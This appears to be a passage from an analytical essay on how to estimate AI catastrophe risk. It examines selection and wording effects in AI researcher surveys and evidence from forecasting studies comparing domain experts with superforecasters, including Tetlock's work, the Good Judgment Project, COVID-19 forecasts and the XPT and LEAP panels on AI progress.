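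Several comparisons suggest that the gap isn't large, or at least not in the direction critics expect. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher median risk estimates, so their underrepresentation lowers the result. Women responded at 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers invited. In 2022 Grace varied the logos on the invitation, including the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for warning about AI. The response rate before reminders stayed at 8% to 9% across the versions, though she cautions that this was not a careful experiment.

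Some people refuse to answer because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they had declined. Twelve did, and two mentioned consequences they expected from such surveys, including pressure to slow AI down and less attention for present-day problems. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of people are too few to show how common this is.

The best evidence against the critics comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest answers were "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little", for people who had come across the subject in a few conversations. The median risk estimate for these two groups combined was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about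 a danger are unlikely to take a survey to warn others about it, so enthusiasts for AI safety aren't responsible for the median. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs.

### What the 5% measures

The same finding makes the number harder to interpret. If people who can't remember thinking about advanced AI give the same median as people who have thought about it, then whatever the second group learned had little effect on their median. One would expect a larger effect if the estimates were based on evidence about catastrophic risk.

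The similarity in estimates may mean that 5% is what people say about a remote possibility they take seriously. A more favourable explanation, which fits no better, is that people who train AI systems every day know how these systems fail and how quickly they are improving, even if they have never thought about extinction. That knowledge may be most of what an expert can contribute. The median also hides a small difference, because people who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates.

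Other answers in the 2023 survey partly support this suspicion. Fifty-five percent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Fifty-four percent considered the problem of AI doing exactly what it is asked, rather than what people want, very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other AI problems. These views are compatible with a 5% risk of extinction if the danger is distant or the public is worried about the wrong things, but most people would expect different answers from researchers who had thought about that risk and meant the figure literally.

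It is also unclear which event the 5% refers to. Grace says one weakness of the survey is that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for permanent disempowerment or something else extremely bad. Some respondents' comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction, and she suspects that researchers worry more about those.

Averaging answers from thousands of respondents reduces the errors that differ from person to person. If individual answers scatter around the group's average with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of 1,321 answers has a sampling error of about 20/√1,321, or 0.55 points. But an error that everyone shares stays the same size however many people answer. Wording effects are partly of this kind, since the same question pushes many people in the same direction.

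In remarks to New Scientist that appear in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, Grace said that the exact percentage was less telling than researchers' general belief that the risk is more than minuscule. People used to assume that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the survey refutes that. She also argues that governments have to guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than decision-makers' unstated guesses. But she says the forecasts are rough, and that it would often be better to respond with dedicated analysis than to act on the exact figures. That analysis could separate evidence gathering from probability judgment.

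### Groups with very different answers

Selection can have much larger effects when people join a group because of their views on AI. The Summit on Existential Security is a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields. In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend and had agreed to make their answers public gave a median chance of 25%, and an average of 34%, that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median answer to ESPAI's closest question, about the next hundred years, was 5%.

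This fivefold difference is hard to interpret from the estimates alone. People join the field because they think the danger is serious, which could explain their high estimates. They have also spent years studying the arguments, and a newcomer who did the same might come to agree with them. Giving the safety leaders' evidence to outside judges would at least test whether it persuades people who didn't choose the field, although the leaders would still influence which evidence the judges saw.

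People interested in AI risk can give even higher estimates than the researchers ESPAI surveyed. Before a public event at Harvard University on AI existential risk, the organisers asked the audience a version of ESPAI's extinction question. The average answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40% to 60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the higher estimates largely to who chose to attend, but also to changes in the question, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

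Selection could work the other way among researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. This optimism need not lower their estimates of risk, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may consider it more dangerous than someone who expects progress to stall soon. Surveys therefore need to ask separately how capable researchers expect AI to become and how well they expect it to turn out.

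Researchers' views also differ by where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may have seen unreleased systems that justify their expectations, or may have more faith in what their employers are building. ESPAI includes company researchers only if they publish at its chosen venues, and it gathers few of the reasons that would help a judge decide between these explanations.

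## Choosing the judges: experts and generalists in past forecasting studies

Passing the experts' reasons to a judge helps only if the judge is better than the experts at turning reasons into probabilities. Nobody can yet test this on AI catastrophes, but researchers have scored a great many forecasts about politics, economics and disease, made by both specialists and non-specialists.

### Political experts inside and outside their fields

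Tetlock's first large study ran for almost 20 years, and he published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, including economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, reports about 29,000 predictions. Other accounts give about 82,000, probably because they count each outcome separately.

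The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists answering questions about their own field were about as accurate as experts from other fields.

Leech checked Tetlock's book and found that the "dilettantes" who kept up with the specialists were also experts with PhDs, working outside their precise area. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, similarly concludes that experts are bad at forecasting but other people are worse. Many people nonetheless remember the dilettantes' result as proof that amateurs can match experts. In an earlier review of the research on this question, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) left Tetlock's book out because nobody had identified any skilled amateur forecasters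 when he did the study.

The study therefore shows that further specialisation added little to the accuracy of people who already had an expert's education, but it doesn't show that a judge can do without that education. The simple rules that succeeded are also of limited use for AI risk, because they need past cases to extrapolate from.

Tetlock also found that experts with a strong need for definite answers were especially likely to exaggerate how well they did on long-range questions in their own field. AI researchers face much the same kind of question when they are surveyed about what AI will do to humanity this century.

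### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament between five research teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin every year. It collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions.

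*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. Every volunteer had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. They forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could update their answers until each question closed, after 102 days on average.

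The researchers randomly assigned volunteers in the tournament to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probability that taught them to look for similar past cases, average any estimates they could find and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others worked in teams whose members shared news and criticised each other's reasons. After the first year, the researchers took the five best forecasters from each of 12 conditions and put these 60 people, the first superforecasters, into five elite teams.

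The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, so the scores here are half of theirs.

| Group | Forecasts in first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, with training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
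| In a team, with training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the score by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. Superforecasters scored 32% below the trained teams. These figures may understate the effect of training, because some of the "untrained" volunteers had taken a different course the year before.

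Random assignment makes the effects of training and teamwork fairly secure. The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain, because the researchers selected talented people and gave them talented teammates at the same time. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and frequent updating improves a score as the outcome becomes clearer. However, they were already far ahead in the first week, when there had been little time to update. Their scores also didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if the first year's results had been mostly luck.

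Superforecasters were better calibrated than other volunteers, but most of their advantage came from discrimination, meaning they were better at telling which events would happen. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10% made them less accurate, so the difference between 20% and 23% was informative. This doesn't show that superforecasters can tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% risk, since both would round to zero.

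Good forecasting habits can lead to a poor score when something unlikely happens. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the rate of such events in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which resolved the question as yes. The trained teams scored 0.72, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have earned, while untrained people working alone scored 0.66 (lower is better). This one result doesn't show that 20% was a bad starting estimate or that the untrained volunteers were better forecasters.

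The project was a contest among educated volunteers. Its experiments showed how to find and improve good forecasters, but didn't compare them with domain experts.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known comparison with experts comes from David Ignatius's Washington Post column of 1 November 2013. He wrote that the project's top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average for intelligence analysts with access to secret data, and attributed this to a participant in the project. The underlying figures had not been published, and it remains unclear what he had seen.

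People later cited a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager in charge of the tournament, and colleagues to support the claim. It covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They point out that fewer than a fifth of these questions had closed when the column appeared, and suggest that Ignatius may have seen the previous year's results.

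Goldstein and colleagues found a gap of 34.7%, with error scores of 0.15 for the project and 0.23 for the analysts. The project's score came from a formula that combined the forecasts of a few dozen superforecasters with those of thousands of ordinary volunteers. The formula gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and promising psychological test results, then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1.

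The analysts' 0.23 came from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the group's probability. The two sides therefore differed in how their forecasts were combined as well as in who made them. Leech and Yagudin show how much this could matter by looking at the project's other results on the same questions:

| How the project combined its volunteers' forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
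|---|---|
| Best formula | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Plain average | Notably worse |

When both groups used a market, the gap mostly disappeared. Much of the 34.7% may therefore have come from the formula. The analysts might have matched the volunteers if someone had applied the same formula to their forecasts, but nobody has reported doing so. The researchers also picked the best formula after seeing the results, but this matters less because several of their other methods came within 2% of it.

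Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler have a reasonable reply. The following year, the project ran a market for superforecasters only and found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and the formula's. A market can evidently do very well if the right people trade in it, so the format alone may not explain the analysts' result. But this reply relies on two comparisons from different years, and a difference that isn't significant may still exist. Superforecasters may well have been better than the analysts, but neither study measured by how much.

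The analysts were also an odd sample of experts. Christian Ruhl, who commented on the review, noted that an analyst specialising in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. That would make the market a poor test of domain expertise. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (Mandel, 2019) describes a bias that could instead favour the analysts. They chose whether to join the market and got regular feedback there, so they were probably better at giving probabilities than most of their colleagues.

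Another study of this market comes closer to separating evidence gathering from judgment, because it looked at what people gained from reading expert analysis. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, gave analysts intelligence reports whose conclusions used phrases such as "it is likely that". The readers estimated the probability each report implied, and also gave their own probability before and after reading it. On average, reading the reports didn't make the readers' forecasts more accurate. But when readers moved their forecasts away from a report's conclusion, those forecasts tended to become more accurate.

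These readers may have found useful facts in the reports while rejecting the writers' conclusions. If so, an expert's evidence can help a judge even when the expert's conclusion is wrong. The result needs to be replicated, because the readers may also have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the reports. Mandel also found that readers who forecast poorly attributed less accurate forecasts to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. A judge who misreads vague words can make good evidence look bad, which is a strong reason to ask experts for specific findings.

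### Forecasting disease

Subject knowledge might matter more for forecasting an epidemic than an election. An outsider can follow an election in the newspapers, but may not know how an infection spreads or how long a hospital takes to report a death.

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). Everyone made four numerical predictions about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year, each with a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The experts were more accurate and better calibrated. They even did better than the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test, so numeracy alone didn't explain their advantage.

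The experts were still far too confident. On average, only 1.8 of their four 75% ranges contained the true figure, whereas three would have if the ranges had been well calibrated. They also substantially underestimated the pandemic. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a British survey from March 2020 in which healthcare workers predicted better than other people but, like them, still greatly underestimated the pandemic.

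Neither survey included people with proven forecasting skill, and organisers would not choose random members of the public as judges. The few studies that did include skilled forecasters found much smaller differences. Leech and Yagudin consider a study by Sell and colleagues the best of these, and in it forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. In an unpublished extension, a crowd of forecasters did about 3% better than a crowd of experts. If the experts had a Brier score of 0.20, that would be an improvement of 0.006. Leech and Yagudin found no other study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, so there is too little evidence to show that either group is better.

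*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three earlier studies that compared human forecasts with statistical models, one on influenza in the United States and two on COVID-19 in Europe. People tended to forecast the number of cases better than the models did, but in the two COVID-19 studies a combination of models forecast deaths better than the combined human forecasts. Counting only self-declared experts didn't change these results.

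A likely explanation is that deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model can calculate many of them from existing figures, whereas cases depend more on how people and governments will react. Models also need good data, which can be lacking early in a crisis. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes weekly surveys of specialists in disease modelling that began in mid-February 2020, when limited testing left models with poor data and no large US modelling effort had been made public. AI catastrophe presents a similar problem, because important decisions have to be made before there is enough data for a model.

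### Skill, practice or pooling

A group of generalists can outperform a group of experts for at least three reasons. Its members may be more skilled, they may have had more practice at giving probabilities and seeing their scores, or the organisers may have combined their answers better. Each explanation suggests a different way to improve AI risk estimates.

There is good evidence for individual forecasting skill. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the project's volunteers and found that the same people tended to do well throughout. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence, open-mindedness and political knowledge, which shows that knowing about the subject helped even the generalists. A statistical model described in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from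 the Good Judgment Project* combined traits like these with working conditions and behaviour, such as how often people updated their forecasts. It had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters (0.64² ≈ 0.41).

If skill is the main explanation, organisers should choose judges by their forecasting records and ignore whether they call themselves experts or generalists. An AI researcher who forecasts well would be a better choice than a generalist with an average record.

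The effects of practice are harder to separate from those of skill, because everyone in the project could see their own scores. The best evidence comes from other fields. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues point to earlier studies that found excellent calibration among meteorologists predicting rain, expert bridge players judging whether they would make a contract, and racetrack bettors. All of these groups got clear, repeated feedback. Meteorologists and bridge players are domain experts, so expertise doesn't prevent good calibration. Tetlock's political commentators may have done badly partly because they rarely learned on the job how often they were wrong.

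This suggests that organisers could train AI researchers instead of replacing them. The 45-minute course improved forecasts for a tournament year, and researchers could practise on questions about AI that resolve within months, although neither they nor superforecasters can practise on human extinction. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created, so organisers could use both selection and training.

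Better pooling perhaps has the largest apparent effect, but its effect is also the hardest to isolate. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best formula beat the plain average of a control group by as much as 60%. That margin probably includes the benefits of training, teams and selection, since the formula drew on people who had received them. Comparing the volunteers' market with the formula is more informative, because the people were similar and the accuracy still differed greatly. To the extent that pooling explains the generalists' success, an organiser could get much of the benefit by combining experts' own probabilities more carefully, without handing their evidence to anyone else.

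None of these explanations comes from a direct test of separating evidence gathering from probability judgment. In most of the comparisons, experts and generalists each gathered their own information and gave their own probabilities. The Good Judgment teams come closest, because their members shared information and reasons before forecasting individually. People who posted more comments to their teammates were somewhat more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2 in both years. The researchers credit the teams' success to members who gathered, shared and discussed information. This makes it plausible that generalists would also benefit from experts' evidence, although the team members got most of their evidence from each other and could ask follow-up questions.

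### Where each group has the advantage

Generalists with good forecasting records are the safer choice when a question resolves within months, depends mostly on public information and resembles questions they have answered before. They can look up the facts they lack, and they can tell from frequent scores when their habits need correcting. Questions about when a government will pass an AI law or how markets will react to a new model fit this description fairly well.

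Experts have more to offer when public information is scarce or easy to misunderstand, as it was in the first months of COVID-19. This may be true of whether a new training method will scale, or whether a safety test measures what its designers intended. Experts have a further advantage if their work gives them regular feedback, as meteorologists' work does. When a quantity has a long and steady record, a simple formula may beat both experts and generalists, and a judge would do well to start from the formula's answer.

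A full estimate of AI risk requires answering questions of all three kinds, then some for which nobody has feedback or data. Organisers might therefore use different judges for different steps, as long as someone tracks how the steps depend on each other.

Leech and Yagudin suspect that knowledge matters more in machine learning than in most subjects forecasters have tackled. Forecasting what larger systems will be able to do requires some understanding of how they work. They gave a 40% chance that it would be better to look beyond generalists to competent machine learning professionals who are keen to forecast. Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, objected that most of the studies in their review didn't include superforecasters, and argued for combining the two groups. Ruhl sees forecasting platforms mainly as a way to identify reliable experts, since a scored record is better evidence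 of reliability than a PhD.

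## Choosing the judges: who has forecast AI progress better

Some of the XPT's AI questions now have known outcomes, so they offer a first check on whether subject knowledge matters more for forecasting machine learning than for forecasting other fields.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. There were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters according to the original report, though the two numbers are swapped in some later summaries. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, while 15 studied long-run risks in general. The organisers approached research labs, university departments and groups working on existential risk, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and picked the applicants with the most expertise. The resulting experts were not a typical sample of scientists, and about 42% had attended an effective altruism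 meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Matt Clancy describes the procedure in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. There were 59 main questions, many covering several dates, and the organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030.

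### Equal scores overall, unequal scores on AI

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The comparison covers the 38 of 172 forecasts whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, counting each date or part of a question separately. These forecasts concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

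Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which both rules tend to predict well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift someone from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation.

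The experts did forecast AI progress better. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
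| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results are compatible with equal accuracy overall because AI made up a small part of the test. Suppose the experts' Brier scores were 0.1 better on the four AI questions and 0.01 worse on the other 34. Their total disadvantage of 0.34 would nearly cancel their total advantage of 0.4. Different experts also answered questions on different subjects, so a climate specialist's mistakes can offset an AI specialist's success in the overall score.

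On two climate questions, experts expected more technological progress than superforecasters did, as they had on AI, but this time it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

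If experts generally expect a lot from the technology they study, that would explain both sets of results. Such a tendency would have helped the AI experts during a period of fast progress, even without special insight. Two climate questions can't establish that the tendency exists, but they make the AI result weaker evidence of insight.

Four AI questions are also very little evidence, because their outcomes were closely related. If they were independent, one could multiply the ratios of the two groups' probabilities:

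(21.4 ÷ 9.3) × (25 ÷ 7.2) × (43.5 ÷ 20.1) × (8.6 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 65

The observed outcomes would then be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which would strongly favour the experts. But the same improvements in language models raised all three test scores and probably helped at the Olympiad too. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the right ratio is closer to two or four, which is a reason to lean only slightly towards the experts on AI capabilities.

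An earlier experiment gives another reason to treat the two groups as similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. He found that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where the actual scores were far into the upper tail of their forecasts.

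### Why accuracy did not predict beliefs about risk

The XPT's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates of AI risk, that would have been some reason to believe those estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

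This is weak evidence that no relationship exists. With 169 people, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a weak link. The participants were also so similar in accuracy that much of the difference between their scores is luck, and luck in forecasting the price of hydrogen is unrelated to views on extinction.

If two people give identical forecasts for 2024 but only one expects disaster by 2100, their 2024 scores will be the same whatever happens that year. Karger and colleagues found something close to this pattern in the XPT. People who were strongly worried about AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how high other participants' long-range AI risk estimates would be.

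Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they no longer expect an outcome to embarrass them. This could explain the worried participants' extreme forecasts, but complacent participants are just as safe from embarrassment. The worried participants may instead expect danger only after AI passes some threshold, in which case they should give moderate short-range forecasts. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

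Neither the superforecasters' record nor the experts' better record on four AI questions is enough to show whether the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk is more credible than the experts' high one. To learn more from short-run questions, organisers would have to find ones on which people worried about AI risk disagree with people who aren't.

### Forecasts made since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, which puts questions about AI to a much larger group of experts. Its panel of 339 includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The organisers chose people policymakers would be likely to consult, rather than people with good forecasting records. The panel also has 60 superforecasters. Most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of the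 IARPA tournament, and the others did very well on Good Judgment's public forecasting site. A sample of the public answers the same questions.

Panel members get a new survey roughly every month, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three. For many questions, they give a median forecast with a low and a high value, and they explain their reasons in writing. These details help to separate two sources of variation that a single median would not show. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation in experts' forecasts to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them.

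In 2025 superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress. AI progress has since exceeded many of both groups' forecasts, as the table shows. The outcomes for revenue, work and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
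|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

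Scoring forecasts early exaggerates this pattern. A forecast of 75% by 2030 can prove too low as early as 2026, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030. Questions where progress is slower than expected therefore stay open, while those where it is faster can be scored early. This bias could not have affected the forecasts for 2025, but they were also too low.

Some of the surprises are also smaller than they look. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the programming result covered only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems solved by at least one model from three to five. Todd reports a higher score of 53%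 by the end of 2025, so the experts' forecast was still too low.

Todd was on the panel and underestimated several of these results. One mistake he identifies is expecting test scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each year, when early on they often come closer to doubling. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 12% four years later, while doubling gives 64%. The doubling has to slow down as scores approach 100%, but by then the steady-increase forecast is far too low. Forecasters of either kind can misjudge a trend this way even when they have good evidence.

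### Mathematics

Mathematics produced the largest errors. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, they gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists problems resolved with substantial help from AI, including the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, and the forced and unforced Navier–Stokes problems, which concern fluid flow.

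LEAP's experts did better. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert said 60%. A quarter said more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Many experts therefore thought success likely by 2040, but if the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years implies only about 6% in the first year. Todd's forecast was 7% by the end of 2027.

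The two panels answered different questions, and substantial help is easier to achieve than an unaided solution. The LEAP experts also answered at least eight months later, in a year when AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Their better result therefore doesn't show that a selected panel forecasts better than a broad survey.

Researchers' longer-range forecasts have also been unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between one year's survey and the next. If forecasters expect to keep revising in the same direction, they should make the revision now. The 13-year change suggests that the earlier answers gave too little weight to faster progress.

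### Who came closest

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the past 18 months the most, while AI experts came closer but still expected it to be too slow. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, as what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months. Todd also counts *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at about 70–90% of its pace.

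A separate survey for 2025 supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals who expected advanced AI fairly soon and thought the risk of catastrophe was high. They would not have qualified as eminent experts or superforecasters, but they got most of the questions about AI research benchmarks roughly right.

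Accuracy alone is not enough reason to pick judges from these groups, because someone who always predicts fast progress will look like the best forecaster whenever progress is fast. Company leaders see unreleased systems, but they also have a commercial interest in promising rapid progress, and would probably have promised it in a slow year too. To tell insight from a fixed opinion, organisers would need to score the same people through a slowdown as well, or on questions about which abilities will improve soonest.

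### Superforecasters change their minds

The ranking of experts above superforecasters may already be out of date. In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones earlier than experts did. One question used METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected systems to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the public 2037.

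Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for artificial general intelligence, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. Here, artificial general intelligence means affordable AI that outperforms at least 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, and the dates are forecasts of when most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. Both groups put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%.

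The organisers could also follow the same people over time. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale that compares it with past technologies. The average rose more among superforecasters (from 7.50 to 7.89) than among experts (from 7.86 to 8.06), but superforecasters had started lower and so had further to rise.

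This suggests that generalists can take in new evidence about AI and revise their views at least as much as specialists, which is encouraging for a procedure that separates evidence gathering from probability judgment. Superforecasters had no chance to use their habit of frequent updating in the XPT, whose forecasts date from before ChatGPT's release.

Superforecasters and experts were still too cautious about the near future. For the end of 2026, the median superforecaster predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.5 hours and the median expert predicted 3.4. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Judges forecasting AI progress therefore need recent evidence and should probably allow for more surprises than seems natural.

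### From capabilities to harm

Even an excellent forecaster of AI capabilities may be a poor judge of AI risk. In a simplified case where catastrophe requires a particular capability, the estimate has two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance the capability arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose two judges each give the capability a 20% chance of arriving by some date. The first thinks it would bring a 5% chance of catastrophe, so their overall risk estimate is 1%. The second thinks it would bring a 0.1% chance, so theirs is 0.02%. If the capability then arrives, the estimates rise to 5% and 0.1%. Both were equally surprised and raised their estimates fivefold, but they still disagree by a factor of 50. Benchmark results have mostly tested forecasts of when capabilities will arrive, whereas much of the disagreement about AI risk is over how likely catastrophe is once they do.

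People who forecast AI capabilities poorly can still forecast the economic effects well. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, although many of them had badly underestimated what AI would be able to do. Someone who predicted the benchmarks perfectly but assumed the economy would respond immediately would have made a worse economic forecast.

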